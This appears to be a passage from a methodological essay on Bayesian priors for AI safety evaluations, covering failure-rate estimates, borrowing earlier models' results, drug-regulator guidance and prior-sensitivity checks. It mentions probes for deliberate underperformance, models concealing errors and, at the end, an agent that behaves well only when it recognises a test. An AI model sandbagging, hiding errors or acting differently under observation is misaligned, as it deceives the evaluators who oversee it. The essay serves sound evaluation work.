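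Suppose an older version of an agent fails one of 50 trials and a newer version fails six. Maximum likelihood estimates the failure rates at 2% and 12%. A normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the difference in log-odds between the versions, with a flat prior on the overall level, changes the estimates to 4% and 10%. This doubles the older version's estimated risk and lowers the newer version's. The apparent deterioration also shrinks, from a factor of 6.7 in the odds of failure to a factor of 2.7. With a standard deviation of 2.5, the estimates are 2.5% and 11.5%, and the factor is 5.0.

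A reviewer deciding whether the update made the agent worse would find the narrow prior reassuring. So whether a prior is cautious depends on the question as well as the data.

In the sex-ratio study, the main danger was a false discovery, so shrinking the estimate towards zero was also the cautious choice. For a safety evaluator, a missed problem is often worse than a false alarm. It is better to estimate the risk as accurately as possible and apply caution when making the decision. For instance, a company could agree to delay a release if there is more than a 10% probability that the failure rate has doubled. Shifting the prior towards danger instead would hide a judgement about which error is worse inside an estimate of facts, and a reader who then added a safety margin would count the same caution twice.

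This answer assumes that the decision-maker sees more than one number. If people will read only one, reporting a one-sided upper bound is a more honest way to be cautious than hiding a safety margin in the prior.

### Borrowing from earlier models

Models change quickly, so results from the previous model, though the most obvious source of a range for a new one, can be a poor guide. The deception probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained on a Llama model was very good at detecting deliberate underperformance. When Natarajan and colleagues used the same instructions to train a probe on Gemma 2 9B, its AUC on that task was 0.518, barely better than chance. A narrow prior for Gemma based on the Llama result would have been badly wrong.

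Drug regulators face a similar problem when a company wants to use results from adults in a trial for children. The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) points out that the adult results alone would often meet the criteria for success. If the company used them at full strength, the trial in children could hardly change the conclusion. The usual solution is discounting, which widens the prior but keeps its centre near the earlier result.

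The FDA distinguishes two kinds of discounting. Static discounting gives the earlier data a fixed weight. A power prior, for example, raises the likelihood of the earlier data to a power between 0 and 1, so with a power of 0.1, ten earlier trials count as one. Dynamic discounting gives the earlier data less weight if they conflict with the new data. The simplest version is a mixture of an informative prior and a vague one, with weights that represent how likely the earlier results are to apply.

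Suppose an earlier model failed two of 200 trials, and the evaluator has 50 trials of a new one.

| Use of the earlier results | Estimated failure rate after 0 failures in 50 | After 5 failures in 50 |
|---|---|---|
| None (uniform prior) | 1.9% | 11.5% |
| Power prior, with a power of 0.1 | 1.7% | 8.6% |
| Mixture, half full strength and half uniform | 1.2% | 10.4% |
| Full strength | 1.2% | 3.2% |

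(The estimates are posterior means, and each method starts from a uniform prior.)

Using the earlier model's results at full strength as the prior gives an estimated failure rate of 3.2% when the observed rate is 10%. The mixture prior mostly avoids this because the weight on those results falls from 50% to 13% after five failures. The weight falls because five failures would be very unlikely based on the earlier results.

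Dynamic discounting is the best answer to the objection that old ranges don't apply to new models, but it works only if the conflict shows up in the new data. After 50 trials without a failure, the weight on the earlier results rises to 96%, and the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 2.6%, compared with 5.7% under the uniform prior. If the new model behaves well in tests but badly in rare situations that neither test covered, those results will make the old range look more reliable than it is. Evaluators also need reasons beyond the data, such as similar training methods, similar tools and an unchanged test, before they give the earlier results much weight.

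### Sceptical and enthusiastic priors

Even with good information, people may want different answers. A developer has a commercial interest in low estimated failure rates. An outside evaluator may gain attention from alarming findings or worry about losing access because of them. These interests can affect which range people choose even when they are honest, because several ranges are usually defensible and people tend to find their preferred one convincing.

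When people disagree about a prior, clinical trial statisticians can analyse the data from the points of view of a sceptic and an enthusiast, rather than seek one prior that everyone accepts. In the 1990s, David Spiegelhalter and colleagues proposed centring the sceptical prior on no effect, with only a small probability that the treatment works as well as its supporters hope. They centred the enthusiastic prior on the hoped-for effect, with an equally small probability of no benefit.

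For an AI example, suppose a developer claims that new training cuts the odds of concealed errors to a quarter, a change of −1.39 in log-odds. The old version conceals errors in 12 of 100 trials and the new version in four. To leave a 5% probability beyond the opposing position, each prior needs a standard deviation of 0.84. (The calculations below treat the estimated change in log-odds as normally distributed.)

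| Prior on the change in log-odds | Centre | Estimated fall in the odds | Probability that the training helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0 | 55% | 94.8% |
| Flat | none | 69% | 97.7% |
| Enthusiastic | −1.39 | 71% | 99.5% |

If the parties had agreed to require 97.5%, the flat and enthusiastic priors would support the developer's claim and the sceptical one would not. More trials could resolve this disagreement, since about 135 of each version would persuade the sceptic too if the failure rates stayed the same. Likewise, a disappointing result is most convincing when even someone who started with the enthusiastic prior would be discouraged by it.

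The FDA mentions both sceptical and enthusiastic priors. It suggests that a sceptical prior may be appropriate after several closely related drugs have failed, or when a new drug is unlikely to be much better than an existing one. In trials with interim checks, a sceptical prior makes it harder to stop early after a lucky run of good results, and an enthusiastic prior makes it harder to give up after a poor start. The FDA also notes that sceptical priors have not been standard practice in drug development, so the precedent is mostly a well-developed proposal.

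In a drug trial, the sceptic doubts that the drug works. In a safety evaluation, an evaluator who uses a prior sceptical of large effects will discount evidence that a developer's fix works, but also evidence that a new model is more dangerous. Evaluators should choose which claim to doubt based on who is making it and who would be harmed if it were wrong.

### What drug regulators ask for

The FDA published its guidance as a draft in January 2026 and doesn't appear to have issued a final version. It isn't legally binding, and companies may propose other approaches. Still, it is the most detailed available account of how a company and a sceptical authority can agree on a prior. The FDA asks companies to do the following when they want to borrow outside information:

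- Specify the whole prior, and justify it, in the trial protocol.
- Set the rules for choosing sources before searching for them, consider unfavourable evidence too, and explain every exclusion. This is to stop a company from using only its best studies.
- Show that the earlier results are relevant, recent and of good quality, preferably with data on individual patients.
- Simulate what would happen if the new data conflicted with the prior, including the case in which the drug has no effect.
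- State how many patients' worth of information the prior contains, and plan analyses with other reasonable priors.

The FDA adds that it can help to choose the borrowing method before seeing the results of the trials that will supply the information. It also recommends early discussions, because agreeing on a prior takes time. A company that consults a panel of experts should first discuss the scope of the exercise with the agency.

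The parties also have to agree on the standard of proof. Without useful outside information, a Bayesian trial can keep the conventional 2.5% limit on the chance of declaring an ineffective drug effective. Borrowing favourable results usually raises that chance. If the FDA and the company agree that the prior accurately summarises the evidence, they can instead decide whether the posterior probability that the drug doesn't work, say 2%, is acceptable for the disease.

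Companies have already used such priors successfully. The main trial of Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent *C. difficile* infection, formally incorporated data from an earlier trial, and the FDA approved the product in 2022. FDA reviewers also accepted borrowing data from adults in supporting analyses of two diabetes drugs for children. They recognised that the disease progresses differently in children but judged the underlying biology similar enough to justify this.

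European regulators are further behind. In its *Concept Paper for the Development of a Reflection Paper* (2026), the European Medicines Agency (EMA) acknowledges that its position on Bayesian methods in confirmatory trials is unclear. Open questions include how to justify a prior, how much weight it may carry and how to control errors when a trial borrows data. The EMA may ask for "tipping point" analyses, which involve finding the prior at which the conclusion changes, followed by a check of whether anyone could reasonably hold that prior. It plans to publish its full position in draft in September 2027 and in final form in June 2028.

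All this documentation takes time. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, the Biotechnology Innovation Organization warned that companies could see parts of the FDA's draft as too burdensome, including those on specifying priors and on sensitivity analyses. AI evaluators would have more reason to complain, since a drug trial can last years and an evaluator may have only a few weeks with a model before its release.

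Much of the burden of justifying a prior comes from borrowing earlier data. The FDA expects less justification for priors that express general uncertainty, so an evaluator who uses a published default can explain it in a paragraph. An evaluator who wants to count an earlier model's 200 trials as evidence about a new model should expect to provide more justification.

The FDA's authority is harder to copy. A company that changes its prior after seeing the data risks losing approval for its drug. AI developers and outside evaluators would have to create a similar commitment themselves, for example by depositing the prior and the decision rule with a third party before the first trial. Neither side could then choose a range to suit the results, though their interests would still conflict.

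## Checking whether the prior decides the result, and reporting it

A prior can decide the outcome of a test even if both sides agreed to it in advance. Suppose a company will release an agent only if there is at least a 95% probability that its failure rate is below 2%, and the agent then passes all 50 trials. With a Beta(1, b) prior and n clean trials, that probability is

1 − 0.98^(b + n).

A uniform prior (b = 1) gives 64%, so the company holds the agent back, whereas a Beta(1, 99) prior gives 95.1% and the company releases it. The evaluator can detect this dependence on the prior with a series of checks, starting before anyone labels a transcript.

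### Simulating from the prior

The evaluator draws failure rates from the prior and simulates a 50-trial test at each rate. Under a uniform prior, every number of failures from 0 to 50 is equally likely, so only 2% of simulated tests have no failures. In about half of the tests the agent fails most of its trials, which nobody expects of a product that is nearly ready for release. The Jeffreys prior and a normal prior on the log-odds with centre 0 and standard deviation 2.5 have the same fault, because both are also symmetric around 50%. Under Beta(1, 99), 66% of simulated tests have no failures and only 0.4% have five or more. This may describe a mature agent fairly, but it is a strong claim, and the evaluator can now ask colleagues whether they believe it.

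Simulation is even more useful when there are many coefficients. *Bayesian workflow* (Gelman, Vehtari and colleagues, 2020) simulated 100 yes-or-no outcomes from logistic regressions with a standard normal prior on each coefficient. The share of positive outcomes varied widely with two inputs but was usually close to zero or one with 15. For a probe with thousands of inputs, the log-odds calculation described earlier serves the same purpose. Because this check uses no labels, the evaluator can revise the prior afterwards without using the data twice.

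### Testing for prior-data conflict

After the trials, the evaluator can calculate the conflict score that Evans and Jang use, which is low when the results would have been surprising under the prior. Three failures in 50 trials score 0.036 under Beta(1, 99), below the usual cutoff of 0.05. Before relying on that prior, the evaluator should find out why the agent failed more often than expected. Evans and Jang would check the model of the data first, since three failures on near-copies of one scenario may show only that the trials weren't independent.

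This check can't settle the release decision. Under each of the four priors, no result is more likely than a clean record, so all four get the highest possible score of 1. The check detects priors that conflict with the data, but here the data are compatible with priors that lead to opposite decisions.

### Refitting under a declared set of priors

The most direct check is to repeat the analysis with other priors. A sensible set contains the main prior, a published default, a weaker prior and one that the most sceptical party would accept. The evaluator should write down the list before seeing the results, so that nobody can quietly drop an inconvenient prior.

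| Prior on the failure rate | Probability that the rate is below 2%, before any trials | After 0 failures in 50 | Clean trials needed to reach 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 2% | 64% | 148 |
| Normal on the log-odds, standard deviation 2.5 | 6% | 74% | about 130 |
| Jeffreys | 9% | 85% | 95 |
| Beta(1, 99) | 86% | 95% | 50 |

Only the Beta(1, 99) prior meets the company's standard. With one fewer trial it would have fallen short, because the probability after 49 clean trials is 94.97%.

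The choice of prior also affects how often the rule passes an unsafe agent. An agent with a true failure rate of 4% has a 13% chance of completing 50 trials without a failure, but only a 0.2% chance of completing 148. If the true rate is 2%, the chances are 36% and 5%. Someone confident in Beta(1, 99) will consider such agents rare and may accept 50 trials, but a regulator who isn't confident in that prior has good reason to ask for the other 98.

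Refitting with different priors is meant to show how much the answer varies, and shouldn't become a search for the prior that gives the most agreeable answer. Rainey (2016), in the *Technical Appendix for “Dealing with Separation in Logistic Regression Models”*, opposes judging a prior by whether its posterior looks reasonable, because this biases the conclusions. Rainey would compute the posterior once, with a prior chosen on its own merits, and use other priors only to show how robust the conclusion is.

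If each fit takes hours, one shortcut, described by Gelman, Vehtari and colleagues, is to compare the spread of the prior with the spread of the posterior. Fifty trials with no failures reduce the standard deviation of a uniform prior by 93%, from 29 percentage points to 1.9. The same trials reduce the standard deviation of a Beta(1, 99) prior by only a third, from 0.99 points to 0.66, so much of the posterior's precision comes from the prior.

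### Strengthening and weakening the prior

A declared set contains only the priors someone thought of. Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues (2021) offer a more automatic check in *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling*. They raise the prior density to a power α, which flattens the prior when α is below 1 and sharpens it when α is above 1. This divides a normal prior's standard deviation by √α and turns a Beta(1, 99) prior on the rate into Beta(1, 98α + 1). They then do the same to the likelihood, which is roughly like changing the number of observations.

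The analyst can see the effect of a different α without refitting the model. Software for Bayesian models usually returns a few thousand draws from the posterior. The analyst weights each draw by its prior density raised to the power α − 1 and recalculates the result. The method works for small changes in α, and it includes a diagnostic to detect when a few draws have too much of the weight. Kallioinen and colleagues implemented it in the R package priorsense.

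The 50 clean trials require no simulation. The table gives the probability that the failure rate is below 2%, where "half" means α = 0.5 and "double" means α = 2.

| Prior | As stated | Prior at half strength | Prior at double strength | Data at half strength | Data at double strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 99) | 95% | 87% | 99% | 92% | 98% |
| Normal on the log-odds, standard deviation 2.5 | 74% | 87% | 49% | 55% | 91% |
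| Uniform | 64% | 64% | 64% | 41% | 87% |

Under a Beta(1, 99) prior, halving the prior's strength lowers the probability more than discarding half the trials does. Weakening the prior by 1% reverses the decision.

Under the normal prior, strengthening the prior and strengthening the data have opposite effects, which Kallioinen and colleagues treat as a sign of prior-data conflict. This prior is centred on 50%, while a clean record suggests a rate near zero. Beta(1, 99) does not conflict with the data, since both favour low rates, but the decision still depends heavily on it.

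The uniform prior seems to pass only because the check is done on the rate scale, where raising a constant to a power leaves it constant. On the log-odds scale the same prior is bell-shaped, and halving its strength there turns it into the Jeffreys prior, which raises the probability from 64% to 85%. Evaluators should therefore never take a flat prior's lack of sensitivity as evidence that the prior has little effect on the result.

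For models with many parameters, Kallioinen and colleagues summarise the change in each posterior as a distance between 0 and 1 and measure how fast it grows as α moves away from 1. They suggest calling a posterior sensitive when this rate is 0.05 or more. For a standard normal posterior, a rate of 0.05 means that the mean moves by about 0.3 standard deviations when α doubles. Sensitivity to both the prior and the data suggests that the two conflict, while sensitivity to the prior but little to the data suggests that the data are weak. Their example of weak data, which is much like the evaluator's case, is a researcher who expects a rare event about once in 1,000 cases and has seen 100 cases without one.

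The check found a problem in a regression of body fat on 13 measurements. Every coefficient had a standard normal prior, and the estimates looked unremarkable, but the coefficient for wrist circumference had a prior sensitivity of 0.12 and a data sensitivity of 0.09. Wrist circumference varies far less than abdomen circumference (a variance of 0.83 compared with 103), so its plausible coefficients are much larger, and the shared prior was too narrow for them. Rescaling the priors changed the estimate from −1.45 to −1.86. The same mistake is easy to make when fitting a probe to unstandardised activations.

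Changing α never shifts a prior sideways, so the check can miss a badly placed centre. It can also miss a prior's influence because the changes are small. In a study of children's ear infections, an unreasonable prior on one parameter noticeably changed the estimated effects of treatment, but the check flagged only that parameter. Kallioinen and colleagues warn against adjusting a prior until the warnings stop. Replacing a software default that caused a warning is reasonable, but if the prior came from real knowledge, the warning is a finding to report.

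### Finding the prior at which the decision changes

A reader whose prior isn't listed can still use the result if the evaluator reports the prior at which the decision changes. This is the "tipping point" analysis that European drug regulators may request.

A prior with one imaginary failure leads to release only if it also has at least 98.3 imaginary passes. With 98.3 passes, it puts 86% probability on a failure rate below 2% before any trials. With half an imaginary failure, 45.3 passes are enough, and the starting probability is 82%. Reviewers can then ask the company why it was so confident before the test.

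However, the tipping point depends on the family of priors. Suppose a developer thinks the agent might have no such fault, and spreads the remaining probability evenly over rates from 0% to 100%. An 11% chance of no fault is then enough to reach 95% after 50 clean trials, but only because most of the alternatives are implausibly high failure rates. An agent that fails 40% of the time would almost never pass 50 trials, so the clean record all but rules out such high rates, and nearly all their probability moves to "no fault". If the alternatives are limited to rates below 10%, the developer must start with a 54% chance of no fault. An evaluator should therefore examine the whole tipping prior, including the part that represents an unsafe agent.

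### Why cross-validation is a poor guide to the scale

With only a few positive examples, a single case can determine which prior scale cross-validation chooses, so cross-validation is not a reliable way to settle the argument over the scale.

Šinkovec, Heinze and colleagues (2021), in *To tune or not to tune*, give two datasets of 100 cases with one yes-or-no input. In both, the input is present in 80 cases, and nine of those cases are positive. Of the 20 cases without the input, none is positive in the first dataset and one is positive in the second. They tuned the weight of an L2 penalty, from 0.000001 to 100, by leaving out each case in turn.

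| Method | Coefficient, first dataset | Coefficient, second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty chosen by cross-validation | no meaningful estimate (weight 0.000001) | 0.06 (weight 100) |
| Firth's correction | 1.7 | 0.55 |
| Normal prior fixed in advance | 1.54 | 0.65 |

Changing one label out of 100 moves the chosen penalty from one end of the range to the other. In the first dataset, an unpenalised model correctly predicts a probability of zero for every case without the input. Any shrinkage would raise those predictions and make them slightly worse, so cross-validation selects almost no shrinkage. In the second dataset, one case without the input is positive. When it is held out, the 19 remaining cases without the input are all negative, so the unpenalised model gives the held-out case a zero probability of being positive. Avoiding this one enormous error takes so much shrinkage that the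 input's estimated effect nearly disappears, although the coefficient used to generate the data was 1.

Šinkovec and colleagues then simulated 1,000 datasets in each of 72 scenarios. The tuned penalties varied widely, and their correlation with the best possible penalties was mostly negative, so datasets that needed more shrinkage tended to get less. The fixed prior put most of its probability on odds ratios between 1/4 and 4 for a one-standard-deviation change in each input. It gave consistently small errors in the coefficient they examined and clearly beat the tuned penalties.

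But these results don't carry over directly to probes. When Šinkovec and colleagues added five inputs that had no effect on the outcome, the penalties tuned by cross-validation generally gave the most accurate predicted probabilities, and the fixed priors made the models overconfident. A probe takes thousands of activations as inputs, most of which may have little to do with the label, so a fixed prior scale has to account for the number of inputs.

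Tuning the prior's scale on related tasks is a good compromise. The evaluator takes several tasks with plenty of labels, such as public deception datasets or past audits, and repeatedly draws training sets with ten labels from each. The evaluator then fixes the scale for the new task at the value that predicted best on average. Gelman and colleagues found some evidence for this approach on 45 datasets, where a single scale chosen for all of them predicted better than a rule of thumb that calculated a separate scale for each, even though the rule's scales averaged close to the best single scale. The approach assumes that the new task resembles the old ones, and the evaluator has to argue for that.

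### Whether a prior hides what the data cannot determine

Maximum likelihood has the advantage of failing visibly when the data are inadequate. An analyst who sees an infinite coefficient or a standard error of 400 knows that something is wrong. With a prior, the estimate always looks plausible, and critics say that this hides the problem and creates a false sense of security.

Gelman and colleagues (2008) answer this objection by pointing out that anyone can also fit the model by maximum likelihood, so nothing has to stay hidden. They add that separation is informative, because an input that perfectly predicts the outcome is probably important. Yet the traditional remedy is to drop that input, and keeping it with an infinite coefficient is awkward. Since effects as large as 10 on the log-odds scale are unlikely, they think it is right to use that knowledge and keep the input.

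Kallioinen and colleagues used a standard weakly informative prior in a logistic regression on 200 Swiss banknotes, half of them counterfeit. Six measurements together separate the two groups perfectly, but the model still returned finite estimates for all six coefficients. All six were sensitive to the prior, with prior sensitivities from 0.07 to 0.25, and four had data sensitivities below 0.05. Two hundred labels are more than many safety evaluators will have, and they still didn't determine the coefficients. Kallioinen and colleagues note that the sensitivity would remain whatever prior they chose.

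Rainey's appendix explains this by proving that, under separation, the posterior for large coefficients is proportional to the prior. In the earlier example of twelve transcripts and an edited test file, the likelihood is within 8% of its maximum at a coefficient of 10. The data therefore hardly distinguish 10 from 20 or 200, so the relative posterior densities at these values depend almost entirely on the prior.

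The reply therefore succeeds for some purposes. The banknote measurements clearly distinguish counterfeits, and dropping them would be foolish. The damage is also usually confined to the separating input. Rainey refitted a published study of nuclear weapons and war by maximum likelihood, with a Cauchy prior and with the Jeffreys prior, and all three fits gave nearly identical estimates for the other inputs. But for the size of a separating coefficient, the option of fitting by maximum likelihood helps readers only if the evaluator uses it and publishes the result.

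For the twelve transcripts, the evaluator can report that the maximum likelihood estimate is infinite, with a 95% profile-likelihood interval from 3.5 upwards, so the data rule out weak effects but set no upper limit. With that reported, readers can easily interpret an estimate of 4.2 from a normal prior with a scale of 2.5. The estimate of 1.8 from a prior with a scale of 1 is below the interval, which should prompt questions about that prior.

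Reporting the posterior mode with a standard error is a poor substitute for reporting the full posterior. Rainey simulated 100 cases with separation and compared the full posterior under a Cauchy prior with the normal approximation that many packages use. The full posterior included much larger coefficients than the approximation suggested. An evaluator who reports only the mode and its standard error would give readers the false security that the critics worry about.

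### What a report should contain

Kallioinen and colleagues note that empirical studies rarely report sensitivity analyses, even when they use Bayesian methods. For a safety evaluation, the essentials fit in a short paragraph or table:

- **The prior in terms of outcomes.** "Beta(1, 99)" means little to most readers. "Before testing, we put 86% probability on a failure rate below 2%" is something they can dispute.
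- **Its source.** This could be a published default, earlier models' results or expert judgement. For a probe, the report should also give the penalty, how the inputs were scaled and whether the loss was summed or averaged.
- **Who chose it, and when.** Readers need to know whether that person worked for the developer and had seen any results. If the prior changed later, the report should give both versions and the reason.
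- **The estimate without it.** For a failure rate, this is the raw count and an exact bound. For a separated regression, it is the infinite estimate and its finite limit.
- **The range of results across the declared priors,** together with the point at which the decision changes.

For the agent in the example, the evaluator could write: "The agent failed none of 50 trials. Without a prior, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 5.8%. The probability that the rate is below 2% is between 64% and 95%, depending on the prior. It reaches the required 95% only under the developer's prior, which the developer set before testing, based on an earlier model. With a uniform prior, the agent would need 98 further trials without a failure to reach 95%." A board could still release the agent, but it would know that it was relying on the earlier model.

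### Failures that no prior repairs

All of these checks assume that the labels are correct. If a grader misses some failures, the count is wrong and so is every posterior based on it. For example, if the grader catches only 70% of failures, the probability that the failure rate is below 2% after 148 apparently clean trials is 88% under a uniform prior, not 95%. The evaluator could add a miss rate to the model, but would have to relabel some transcripts carefully to estimate it.

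A test can also leave out the situations in which the agent fails. If 10% of real sessions involve a kind of task the test leaves out, and the agent fails 20% of those sessions, the overall failure rate is at least 2%. Evaluators can fix this by sampling from real use, or by testing the missing tasks separately and weighting the results by how common each kind of task is.

The hardest case is an agent that behaves differently when it recognises a test. If it always behaves well under test, 50 clean trials are equally likely whatever its failure rate in deployment, whether 0.1% or 10%, so the posterior for that rate is the same as the prior. Power-scaling would not reveal this, because the fitted model uses one failure rate for both settings. To learn about the deployment failure rate, the evaluator needs evidence from deployment or tests that the agent can't distinguish from it.
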